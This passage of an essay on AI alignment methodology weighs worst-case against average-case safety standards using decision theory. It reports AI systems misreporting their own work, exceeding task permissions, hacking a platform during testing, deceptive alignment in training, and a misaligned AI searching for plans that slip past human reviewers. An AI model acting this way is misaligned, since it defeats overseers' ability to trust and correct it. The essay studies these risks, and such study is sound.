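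A steady improvement in ability can cause a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose human raters approve honest work 90% of the time, and approve deceptive work only when they fail to notice the deception. A model that always did whatever earned the most approval would stay honest until it could fool the raters more than 90% of the time. If its chance of fooling them started at 60% and rose by two percentage points a month, developers would see only honest work for 15 months. The model would then switch to deception, which the raters would miss more than 90% of the time.

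Real models don't choose their behaviour this neatly. They often misbehave before they are good at it, which gives developers clumsy failures to learn from. Wang and colleagues found more deception and more attempts to sabotage oversight in models that had learned to cheat on coding problems.

Warnings can also appear inside a model. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data in different proportions. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A developer watching the feature would have known about the problem before ordinary tests revealed it.

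Christiano gives some support to the case for gradual change. In the comments on *My research methodology*, he said he was much more optimistic than one of his critics that "winging it" would work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation. The ARC report describes a similar hope, that developers can get by with AI whose work people can still check, and use it to help solve alignment before building anything more powerful. Christiano and his colleagues don't say this will fail, but they want a method that would also protect people if progress is fast or the world's response is badly coordinated.

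Whether early failures give a useful warning depends partly on where people look. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested versions of GPT-4o whose training data included insecure code. The models gave more misaligned answers when the prompt included coding-related text, such as a code template. Testers who only held ordinary conversations with them would have underestimated the problem. Wang and colleagues admit that theirs was a fairly easy case, since they already knew what bad behaviour to look for and the model produced it readily.

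We can't always foresee problems in large models by testing small ones, either. In the insecure-code experiments, the only two open models that became misaligned with both seeds had more than 200 billion weights. But other researchers cited by Wang and colleagues used different training data and got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with 14 billion.

Developers also have to respond to a warning in the right way. Chen and colleagues point out that repeatedly training a model to pass the tests it failed may fix only what the tests measure, and may even teach the model to hide its misalignment. The clumsy failures would then disappear whether or not developers had solved the problem.

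On balance, the evidence so far favours the people who expect some early failures. But it comes from systems that people can still mostly check, so it doesn't show how long the warnings will continue once that is no longer true.

### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. The model sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking with the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools and services when this could be unsafe.

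The model had improved in other ways, becoming better at complex tasks and less likely to give up on them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to push through obstacles.

Supporters of the worst-case standard can point out that OpenAI has as much experience training such models as almost anyone, and it still got a result it didn't want. It had planned to launch the model within weeks and did not yet know what had gone wrong. The tests also revealed the problem only because the model misbehaved during them, which a deceptive AI would have reason to avoid.

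Their opponents can reply that OpenAI didn't need to predict the result, because it tested the model before releasing it. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which it doesn't name. That sounds like the kind of measurable setback engineers deal with all the time. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*, OpenAI hopes to build future models on the same base, so it may not have lost most of its work.

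I think this case supports the opponents, but only weakly. We can't estimate how often tests catch bad models from one that they caught, because we might never hear about the ones they missed. None of these reports describes GPT-6.1 Astra resisting correction, so it isn't a clear example of egregious misalignment, and it provides little evidence about whether tests would catch one.

A model can also do harm during testing, before it is released. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's unreleased agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Developers who rely on tests to catch problems before release therefore need the tests to be safe.

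### From ignorance to every possible world

Even if nobody knows how future systems will generalise, and we may get little warning, it doesn't follow that a method has to work for every way they could generalise. An engineer designing a flood wall doesn't know how high the river will rise in the next century. She builds the wall for a height that the river will very probably never reach, but not for every height that is physically possible.

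A commenter on *My research methodology* made a similar point about bridges. Most possible designs would fall down, but a bet that a newly finished bridge will stay up would usually win, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Another commenter replied that this depends on somebody knowing how to design a bridge that stands, and that nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent for AI. The reply also suggested that bridges often fell down for thousands of years, until builders had seen enough of them fail. This is a reason for pessimism about early attempts at alignment, but not for treating every conceivable failure as equally important.

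Partial knowledge can be useful without ruling anything out. In Chen and colleagues' test, failures appeared in about 22% of cases. Suppose a forecaster is right 70% of the time, both when a failure will appear and when it won't. If it predicts no failure, the chance of one falls to

(0.22 × 0.3) / (0.22 × 0.3 + 0.78 × 0.7) ≈ 11%

A developer who applies an average-case or quantile standard would welcome a forecast that helped halve the risk, but that forecast would make no difference under the worst-case standard because the failure would still be possible.

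Ignorance alone does not justify the worst-case standard. The argument also needs something like a rule for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown, or a practical reason for researchers to concentrate on bad cases.

Its defenders do have a good reply, which is that our partial knowledge is least reliable where we need it most. Many alignment methods rely on people being able to check an AI's work, or on the AI being unable to tell when they are testing it. Both conditions hold because present systems are limited, and both are likely to fail as AI becomes more capable. More data from today's models doesn't help much. If raters correctly judge 10,000 answers they understand, we learn very little about how they will judge answers they don't.

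The toxic persona may be another example. People can recognise this feature because the models learned it from human writing. Vetter and colleagues traced the features they found back to web pages about villains and domination. A future system that learned mostly by trial and error might have no feature so easy to recognise, and a method that relied on finding one would then stop working.

This reply supports a narrower rule than the worst-case standard, namely that a method shouldn't depend on facts likely to change as AI improves. It could still depend on facts likely to last, such as Christiano's example of tasks that models can already do. He seems open to this, since he says he would be "thrilled" to have a method that relied on clearly defined quantities that researchers could measure and track as models grow.

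Researchers would then have to decide which facts will last, and that decision is itself a prediction about future systems. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more prone to emergent misalignment, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. But they also cite an earlier study of models with up to 32 billion weights in which the larger ones were, if anything, less misaligned. That result wasn't statistically significant, but a developer with evidence only from the smaller models could easily have expected the problem to shrink as models grew.

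## Other reasons to plan for bad cases, and what each one supports

Our ignorance about training doesn't by itself justify rejecting a method over one very unlikely world, so defenders of the worst-case standard need other reasons. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, listed several in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* in December 2021. He thought people, himself included, often confused these reasons with one another. They call for different replies when someone says a bad case is far-fetched.

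| Reason to plan for the bad case | Reply to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| An opponent is optimising against you | It would be a strange thing to do, but the opponent is looking for things like it |
| Most of the options are bad | I disagree, and we should argue about how common the bad options are |
| You want a general solution | Perhaps, but a solution to this case will probably work in easier ones too |
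| Your effort matters most in bad worlds | Yes, but this is where I can make the most difference |
| Many small risks add up | This one probably won't happen, but it's still worth preventing |

Shlegeris also mentions Ryan Greenblatt's point that people generally plan too optimistically. Mary Phuong, who discussed the post with Shlegeris, suggested separating the question of when to expect things to go badly from the question of when to work on cases where they do. For example, having an opponent is a reason to expect things to go badly, while wanting a general solution is only a reason to work on cases where they do.

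### Opponents and training processes

Suppose ten people review every plan an AI proposes, and one plan in 10,000 would do serious harm without their noticing. A plan picked at random is very unlikely to be one of these, but a misaligned AI that looks through 100,000 plans for one is almost certain to find it. If the reviewers improve until only one plan in 100,000 is harmful and gets past them, the AI still has a 63% chance of finding one in the same search, and it can get back to near certainty by looking through a million.

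Shlegeris concludes that when something is optimising against us, we should search hard for systems that we can strongly argue are infallible. This is close to Christiano's worst-case standard, but it covers only what a misaligned AI might do once developers have built one. Christiano's standard also covers which model comes out of training, and Shlegeris noticed a mistake in his own thinking on this point.

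Gradient descent only lowers the training loss. It doesn't search for misaligned models that could pass through training undetected and then kill everyone, so the risk depends on how common such models are among the ones it might find. If half of the models it might find are aligned, we have a 50% chance of surviving. If developers make the misaligned ones 100 times less likely, they cut the risk by a factor of 100, even though some are still possible. However, blocking 99% of the ways past a team of reviewers may achieve very little, because a misaligned AI can look for the ways that remain and needs only one.

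*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that involves both kinds of search. It represents human values as a function that scores every state of the world from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the AI's scores differ from ours by more than α only in a region with probability less than β. However small α and β are, some scoring function satisfies this guarantee and still leads to disaster. The proof builds one by taking the human scores and adding a very thin spike at the state that people like least, so that the AI gives that state a score of 1. An AI with enough power over the world will then steer towards it.

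Making the spike thinner doesn't help, because the AI is looking for the highest score. But Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that such scoring functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They expect the most natural functions that satisfy a strict guarantee to be well aligned. To calculate the risk, they would need a probability distribution over the functions that training might produce. Assuming that training tends to produce simple functions isn't enough, because how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it.

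One proposal is to limit how hard an AI searches. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the best fraction of its options instead of always taking the very best. If the spike covers one state in a million and the quantilizer picks evenly from the top 1% of states, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing on the spike each time. Someone using an average-case standard might accept that risk, but a breaker could still describe a case where the quantilizer lands on the spike.

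A training process is somewhat like an opponent, though, because both optimise. In a dialogue published by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky has a security expert say that what matters "isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". Gradient descent optimises hard for a low loss, so if misaligned models have a lower loss, it will tend to find them even though it isn't optimising for misalignment. This happens in the SmartVault when people make labelling mistakes and the human simulator copies them.

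Counting possible models can therefore be misleading. If only one model in 1,000 is misaligned, but training is 2,000 times as likely to produce it as any one of the others, the chance of getting it is 2,000/2,999, or about 67%. Shlegeris's correction still holds as long as "common" means likely to result from training.

Shlegeris cites Scott Garrabrant's post *Optimization Amplifies*. Garrabrant also thinks any strong optimisation makes small errors matter more. He imagines drawing random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeping the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the winner could easily be near either end. With a million, it will almost certainly be very close to 1, because 1 is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is. If the target moves to 0.501, the winner will be close to 0 instead. Garrabrant concludes that we need a deep formal understanding of AI, like the one we have of steam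 engines, but he calls certainty that a system is safe "an impossibly high standard".

### When most of the options are bad

Shlegeris's example of a space full of bad options comes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that "there are more paths to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment". A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training so that training won't change its goal.

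Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that runs through a small grid five times. The developers want it to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. They adjust it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal and it never goes there again. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it can go to B on the other three. A robot with the goal of reaching some other square could have the same reason to pretend. Many different goals could therefore produce perfect behaviour in training, only one of which is the goal the developers want.

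The robot pretends only because it cares about what happens after training changes it, knows roughly what training is selecting for, and expects the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues warn that showing these conditions are possible does not show they are likely.

We also can't turn the number of bad goals into a probability without knowing which goals training favours. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training may favour simple shortcuts over aligned behaviour, even when only aligned behaviour achieves the lowest possible loss. A Google DeepMind report, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), rates one route to deceptive alignment from "very unlikely" to "plausible", depending on the model's built-in tendencies and how people use it.

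This reason to plan for bad cases depends on how probable dangerous models are. If most of the models that training might produce are dangerous, the method will also fail an average-case or quantile test, so we don't need the worst-case standard to reject it. If only a few are dangerous, this reason no longer applies.

### Small risks, optimistic plans and general solutions

Shlegeris doesn't think it very likely that a terrorist will join the people labelling an AI's training data and poison it. But he thinks there are probably 100 scenarios about as plausible, and that it's worth some people's time to prevent them. If each has a 0.1% chance of happening and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

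1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Preventing half of the 100 risks reduces this to about 4.9%. That would be valuable progress under an average-case standard, which also gives a reason to start with the risks that are most likely or easiest to prevent. Under the worst-case standard, a method fails if it allows even one of the 100, just as it would if it allowed all of them.

Greenblatt's point about optimism is a reason to correct our estimates. If failures that a team gave a 1% chance have happened 5% of the time, the team should use 5% next time. It may then reject a method it would otherwise have accepted, but it doesn't have to reject every method that could conceivably fail.

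Wanting a general solution comes closer to supporting the worst-case standard. Shlegeris compares it to the cryptographer's assumption that someone reads every message. Researchers can also make this kind of assumption about a single fact. For instance, people working on a training method to prevent rare failures may assume they have no tools for seeing inside the model, even though they expect to have some, because they want a method that doesn't depend on them.

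This is a good way to choose a research problem as long as nobody has yet convinced the researcher that the pessimistic assumption makes the problem impossible, a condition Shlegeris includes in his reply. But it gives no reason to reject methods that rely on the tools. Developers may well prefer such a method if the tools turn out to work.

### Where effort makes the most difference

Shlegeris's argument about effort assumes that the chance of success follows a logistic curve. Let a be the amount of progress on alignment and d the difficulty of the problem, measured on the same scale. The chance of success is

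p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

A little extra progress raises p at a rate of p(1 − p), the slope of the curve. The table shows the effect of increasing a by 0.5.

| Chance of success before | Slope p(1 − p) | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 15.5% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 62.2% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 93.7% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 99.4% |

The slope is about 25 times as steep at 50% as at 1% or 99%. Someone who expects alignment to go well can therefore do more good by preparing for a world where alignment is harder than they expect. Shlegeris says this is why many prominent researchers who put the chance of disaster well below 50% still focus on surprisingly bad scenarios.

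Someone who expects disaster should do the opposite and work on worlds better than they expect. Shlegeris credits this point to another of Yudkowsky's dialogues, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, in which an investor asks a security expert to advise a careless company that makes trading drones. The expert puts the odds against the company at 1,000,000 to 1 and thinks very tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1, which would raise the chance of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. A project that started with a 15% chance would be a much better use of her time, because good advice might raise that chance to 30% or even 80%.

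This argument doesn't support the worst-case standard, because in the very worst worlds the chance of success is close to zero and the curve is almost flat. It also needs an adjustment for how likely each world is. The expected benefit of a little progress that helps in only one world w is roughly proportional to

P(w) × p(1 − p)

where P(w) is the probability of that world and p is the chance of success in it. A world with a 50% chance of success deserves more effort than one with a 99% chance only if it is at least about one twenty-fifth as likely. The breaker's unlikely worlds would often fail this test.

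In the comments, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gave further reasons not to focus automatically on worlds with a 50% chance of disaster. If everyone else is working on those worlds, a newcomer should probably choose the neglected ones with a 90% chance. If equal numbers of people work on each kind of world, those with a 10% chance may be a better choice than those with 50%, because progress may be easier there. Many ideas are useful in more than one kind of world, and so are the skills and organisations that researchers build while developing them. Steinhardt also expects most worst-case assumptions to make alignment impossible, and he is more optimistic than Shlegeris that assumptions based on experiments will still hold for much more capable AI.

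### Finding and discarding ideas quickly

Christiano gives a different practical reason in *My research methodology*. He thinks the worst-case standard could make research easier, partly because the builder and breaker can work quickly. If thinking of a failure story takes a day and running a good experiment takes three months, a researcher could discard an idea every day while one experiment runs.

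The worst-case standard also makes simple cases more useful. A model that reasons only by logical deduction isn't realistic, but researchers can work out on paper what an algorithm would do to it. If the algorithm fails in that case, that is enough to show it needs more work. Someone who cared only about likely cases would first have to show that real models behave similarly.

Christiano's 2021 estimate of a 25–50% chance of success came largely from what he called a "soup of optimistic intuitions", and he said it would be crazy to be confident on that basis. Ten years earlier he had felt rather hopeless about the problem, but he had since come to think that AI assistants could help people make judgements they couldn't make alone. He was also encouraged that modern machine learning relies largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working as models grow, since perhaps alignment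 could rely on similar ones.

These are reasons to try, but they are stronger evidence about his experience than about the problem. The 2022 contest provides some opposing evidence, since ARC had a counterexample to every main family of proposals.

He thought the gamble was worthwhile partly because even failure might reveal a hard case. A commenter suggested a possible hard case for any method that uses weaker AI systems to help check stronger ones. In it, every model capable enough to help would also be strong enough to be dangerous and too hard for people to check unaided. Developers would then have to rely on a dangerous helper before they had any way of catching it. The commenter compared this to evolution, which went from early mammals that couldn't have helped to humans who might have been dangerous, perhaps without producing any animal that was both useful and safe. If this were the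 hard case, developers would know that their method depended on finding a suitable helper, and could look for one.

Another commenter thought the claim about speed was misleading, because researchers can't accept an algorithm until they have ruled out every plausible failure story. The commenter guessed that this would require understanding how the algorithm behaves, the slow work Christiano hoped to avoid. They also worried that solutions to toy problems would fail in practice.

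Christiano replied that researchers can work quickly until they have an algorithm that succeeds in all the toy cases and is hard to fault. He thought they were a long way from having one. He suspected that such an algorithm would have roughly the right form, but said it was an open question how close it would be to one that actually works.

His reply is convincing for early research, when most ideas are bad and researchers can throw away a few good ones without much loss. Speed is a much weaker reason to use the standard when developers have to decide whether to deploy a particular system. By then they need to know how that system behaves, and they may have no better one to use instead. Christiano wants experiments to run alongside theory from the start, partly because he thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming.

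## Minimax and ambiguity-averse decision rules as a justification

Fast research and simple test cases are good reasons to study unlikely worlds, but they don't justify rejecting an algorithm because it fails in one of them. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when we don't know what will happen, offers a more direct argument. Some of its rules don't use probabilities, and others use only what we know about them. If one of these is the right rule for people who can't predict what training will produce, it might justify the worst-case standard.

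### Expected loss, minimax and regret

Suppose a developer has three options and there are three possible worlds. The tested method is cheap and has worked on every model so far. It still works in world 1, causes some ordinary mistakes in world 2, and produces an egregiously misaligned AI in world 3. The robust method is expensive but avoids disaster in all three. The developer can also choose not to deploy the system, in which case the loss is the same in every world because nobody gets the benefits. The losses in the table are invented.

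| Option | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Expected loss | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested method | 1 | 5 | 100 | 2.35 | 100 | 70 |
| Robust method | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20.1 | 30 | 19 |
| Not deploying | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 39 |

The expected loss is the weighted average that the average-case standard uses. If the three worlds have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the expected loss of the tested method is

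0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.35

A developer who minimises expected loss will choose the tested method by a wide margin.

For people who have no such probabilities, the statistician Abraham Wald recommended the minimax rule, which picks the option A whose largest loss L(A, w) is smallest. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes a 1950 passage in which Wald calls the rule reasonable, in general, when a probability distribution doesn't exist or the experimenter doesn't know it. In the table, each option's largest loss is 100, 30 and 40 respectively, so under this rule the developer should choose the robust method.

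Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility its best-known set of axioms, suggested using regret instead. The regret of option A in world w is

R(A, w) = L(A, w) − (the smallest loss available in w)

In world 3 even the best option loses 30, so the tested method has a regret of 70 there. The robust method's largest regret is 19, in world 1, where the developer could have lost only 1. Minimax regret therefore also favours the robust method. A drawback of regret is that it depends on which other options are available, so adding an option that nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others.

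Neither rule uses the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, so the answers would be the same if world 3 had a probability of one in a billion. Ignoring the probabilities seems wasteful if the developer knows them, and more sensible if she knows nothing about them. Most real decisions are somewhere between these extremes, and an experiment with coloured balls shows how people behave in such cases.

### Ellsberg's urn

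Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked people to imagine an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are either black or yellow, without being told how many there are of each. They can bet on the colour of one ball drawn at random.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II. Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
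| III. Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV. Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People often prefer bet I (red) to bet II (black), and bet IV (black or yellow) to bet III (red or yellow). No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices. If you think red is more likely than black, you should also think "red or yellow" is more likely than "black or yellow", since the chance of yellow is the same in both. In each pair, these people choose the bet whose odds they know, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion.

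These choices violate one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a choice between two actions shouldn't depend on cases where both have the same outcome. Bets I and II both pay nothing if the ball is yellow, and bets III and IV both pay $100. Apart from that, the two pairs are identical, so anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV.

Ellsberg tried the problem on colleagues, under what he called nonexperimental conditions. Some, including Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu, kept to the axioms or said they would. Howard Raiffa broke them by intuition and felt guilty about it. Others, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, thought it over and decided to go on breaking them.

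The urn example doesn't support Wald's minimax rule. All four bets have a worst result of $0, so someone who followed the rule would be indifferent between them. The largest possible regret is also the same for all four. People who prefer to bet on red are using their knowledge that exactly a third of the balls are red.

Ellsberg thought that ambiguity depends on the amount, reliability and consistency of the information people have. He expected ambiguity would probably be high for the results of research and development, and for the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. The behaviour of future AI systems seems to fit his description well, since there is little direct evidence and the experts disagree.

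### A set of probability distributions

*Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) begins with a couple, John and Lisa, who are considering extra insurance against heart disease and find that estimates of the risk vary. They could pick one estimate, average them all, or keep the whole range and ask how badly each insurance choice might turn out within it.

Gilboa and Schmeidler, whose paper appeared in a journal in 1989, turned this last approach into a rule. Let C be the set of probability distributions that a person considers possible. For each option, she works out the expected loss under every distribution P in C and keeps the largest:

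V(A) = max over P in C of Σ P(w) L(A, w)

She then chooses the option with the smallest V. For Ellsberg's urn, C contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3 and splits the other 2/3 between black and yellow. The lowest chances of winning bets I to IV are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, respectively, so she prefers I to II and IV to III, as Ellsberg's subjects did.

Gilboa and Schmeidler replace the sure-thing principle with two weaker conditions. Their version of the original principle, called independence, is the condition that if you prefer option f to option g, you should also prefer a lottery between f and any third option h to a lottery with the same odds between g and h. They require this only when h gives the same result in every world, and they call this weaker condition certainty-independence.

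They weaken it because a third option can act as a hedge. A prize for yellow offsets the uncertainty in a bet on black, because the black and yellow balls always add up to 60. It doesn't do this for a bet on red.

Their other condition, uncertainty aversion, is that if you are indifferent between two options, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. For example, you could toss a coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Your chance of winning is then 1/3 whatever is in the urn, whereas a bet on black alone might have no chance of winning.

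Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that someone satisfies these conditions, along with some standard ones, if and only if she behaves as if she is following their rule with some set C. If C contains a single distribution, the rule is the same as minimising expected loss. If C contains every distribution over the worlds in W, it includes the ones that put all the probability on one world, so the rule becomes Wald's minimax. The theorem doesn't determine which set anyone ought to have.

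Suppose the developer knows that the probability p of world 3 is at least 0.01 and at most some upper limit. Worlds 1 and 2 share the rest in a ratio of 10 to 1. Then

expected loss of the tested method = (1 − p) × 15/11 + 100p ≈ 1.36 + 98.64p

expected loss of the robust method = 20(1 − p) + 30p = 20 + 10p

Both methods' expected losses rise with p, so each is largest at the upper limit. At a limit of 10%, the tested method's largest expected loss is 11.2 and the robust method's is 21, so she chooses the tested method. She switches to the robust method once the limit exceeds about 21%. At a limit of 50%, the losses are 50.7 for the tested method and 25 for the robust one.

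Under the worst-case standard, if losses of 50 or more count as egregious misalignment, the tested method fails at any of these limits. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule supports that verdict only if the developer can't rule out a fairly high probability for world 3. If she is confident that the probability is below 20%, under their rule she should still use the tested method. At these stakes, ambiguity aversion therefore gives little reason to reject a method because of the breaker's very unlikely failure stories, since not knowing how likely a failure is differs from believing that it is unlikely but possible.

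She could also ask how wrong her best guess might be. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng used to study the simplex method, uses a similar idea. In the version used in online learning, an adversary may choose any distribution that is not too concentrated compared with a reference distribution. Suppose the developer starts with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 for worlds 1, 2 and 3, and allows each world to be up to k times as probable as she thinks. The worst distribution for the tested method gives world 3 as much probability as allowed and world 2 the rest. She switches to the robust method when k reaches about 18. Many people would find it easier to say whether their estimate could be 18 times too low than to name an upper limit directly.

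### Adding a fourth world

Suppose someone describes a fourth world in which both methods fail and lose 100, while not deploying still loses 40. The largest losses become 100, 100 and 40, so the minimax choice is not to deploy. Minimax regret leads to the same choice, since the largest regrets are now 70, 60 and 39. The developer has learned nothing new about the first three worlds or about how likely the fourth is.

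A small change to the fourth world alters the answer again. Suppose that if she doesn't deploy, a careless competitor will, and she loses 100 in that case too. All three options now have a largest loss of 100, so the minimax rule can't rank them. But no option carries any regret in the fourth world, because all three are equally bad there, so a developer who minimises regret goes back to the robust method.

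The result therefore depends mostly on which worlds are admissible. A breaker who can add any non-contradictory world can nearly always find one in which every method fails. Both methods would then fail the worst-case standard, and not deploying wouldn't pass either because it isn't competitive. Decision theorists usually take the list of worlds as given, so their rules can't settle which worlds belong on it.

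Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is less sensitive to a new world if the developer can limit that world's probability. Suppose she keeps the original proportions for worlds 1 to 3 and gives world 4 a probability of at most 1%. The tested method's largest expected loss rises only from 2.35 to about 3.3, and the method remains the best choice. Not deploying becomes better only if world 4's probability could exceed about 39%. But she has to defend the limit she sets, which can be as hard as deciding whether to include the world at all.

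### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) gave the best-known argument against choosing by the worst case. Maximin is minimax applied to payoffs instead of losses, so it picks the option whose smallest payoff is largest.

In Harsanyi's example, you live in New York and must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that you would have to fly to the next day. The worst outcome of staying is having a poor job, while the worst outcome of going is dying in a plane crash. Under maximin, you must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much you want the Chicago job. He added that someone who took the principle seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

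He thought the basic mistake in maximin was to let an event control a decision however small its probability. He accepted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when their expected utility is about the same as under the Bayesian rule. When the two rules lead to clearly different decisions, he thought the Bayesian choice was always the sensible one.

This objection works well against minimax as a general guide to life, but less well against ambiguity aversion, because airlines have good records of how often planes crash. Suppose taking the dull job is a loss of 10 units and dying is a loss of a million, and you know that the chance of a crash is between one in ten million and one in a million. The largest expected loss from going to Chicago is 1, so under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule you should get on the plane. As the upper limit on the chance of a crash falls towards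 zero, the effect of a possible crash on your decision does too.

Harsanyi was attacking John Rawls, who had asked what principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls thought maximin suited only situations where people have good reason to distrust any probabilities, care little about gains above what they can guarantee, and would find the worst results of the other options unacceptable.

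Decisions about AI only partly fit this description. Developers do have some reason to distrust their probabilities, and few people would accept an AI that takes power from humanity. But developers care a great deal about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum. In world 1, the robust method does 19 worse than the tested one, and a company may not be willing to accept that loss. This problem motivates Christiano's competitiveness requirement.

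In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also stressed that maximin as a principle of fairness is very different from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and he gave reasons for the first that don't depend on the second. So someone can agree with him that society should give priority to its worst-off members without having any view on how to choose an alignment algorithm.

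### Changing plans and refusing information

Harsanyi's example involves a single decision. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) argues that ambiguity aversion causes worse problems when people make a series of decisions and learn something between them.

Their argument also works with Ellsberg's urn. Suppose a woman will win $100 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, she will hear this and then bet on red or black. Before the draw, she plans to bet on black, because this gives her a 2/3 chance of winning whatever is in the urn. Then she hears that the ball is not yellow. If the urn contains n black balls, the chance of red is now 30/(30 + n), which lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so she abandons her plan and bets on red.

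If she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, she can end up worse off for certain. Suppose she could have had bet III, on red or yellow, for free, but pays $1 to play this game because she expects to bet on black. After she changes her mind, she holds bet III and is $1 worse off than if she had taken it for free.

If she does see it coming, she will want to avoid the information. Choosing black without hearing anything is worth at least $66.67 to her on average, but if she hears whether the ball is yellow, she will switch to red and can count on only $33.33. She would therefore pay up to $33.33 to avoid free information that can't change what is in the urn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who chose to ignore data in this way should be embarrassed.

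She could also make herself stick to the plan. But then her choice between red and black would depend on the prize for yellow, even after she knows that the ball isn't yellow. She would bet on black if she had paid for the yellow prize and on red if she hadn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of letting money you can't get back affect what you do next.

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi accepts the examples but thinks they show a trade-off between three things we want from a theory: that it allows any attitude to ambiguity, that people carry out their plans, and that they ignore events that can no longer happen when they make a choice. We can have any two of these in full, but not all three. Siniscalchi agrees that someone who ends up worse off for certain is being irrational, but he sees nothing irrational in her avoiding information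 that she knows would change her mind. The information still has value for her, but being able to commit to the plan is worth more.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated this kind of defence. They argue that a smoker who throws away his cigarettes is guarding against an urge he can't argue himself out of, whereas the woman with the urn is guarding against her own way of reasoning, which she is free to change. Siniscalchi replies that if she keeps her preferences after thinking it all through, critics who call them embarrassing are only expressing their own preferences. Neither side can prove the other wrong, because they disagree about what a rational person should find embarrassing.

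An AI developer that chose by Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule might have a reason to skip a free safety test, because the result would lead it to abandon a plan it now prefers. It could avoid this by deciding in advance what to do after each possible result and giving someone else the power to enforce those decisions. A developer that can't commit in this way would be better off with a different rule, since refusing to look at evidence seems unlikely to make AI safer.

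Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept ambiguity aversion in one kind of case, where an opponent can manipulate the odds. If the person offering you a bet on black also filled the urn, you would be wise to bet on red. They suggest that Ellsberg's subjects were following a habit that serves them well against real opponents, even though the experiment had no opponent. This matches Shlegeris's distinction between a misaligned AI, which can act as this kind of opponent, and gradient descent, which can't.

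### Whether high stakes are enough

A Bayesian can also be very cautious without using any of these rules. Suppose we replace the tested method's loss in world 3, which was 100 in the original table, with X and keep the probabilities at 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The tested method's expected loss is then 1.35 + 0.01X, while the robust method's is still 20.1, so the robust method is better when X exceeds 1,875. Someone who thinks that losing control of AI would be thousands of times worse than an ordinary setback doesn't need minimax to reject the tested method.

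A Bayesian can also choose without knowing the probabilities. If she thinks the probability of world 3 could be anything from 1% to 50%, with no value more likely than another, she uses the average, 25.5%. With X back at 100, this is above the 21% at which the robust method becomes better. The two approaches disagree only when the upper limit is between about 21% and 41%, where Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule selects the robust method and the Bayesian still prefers the tested one.

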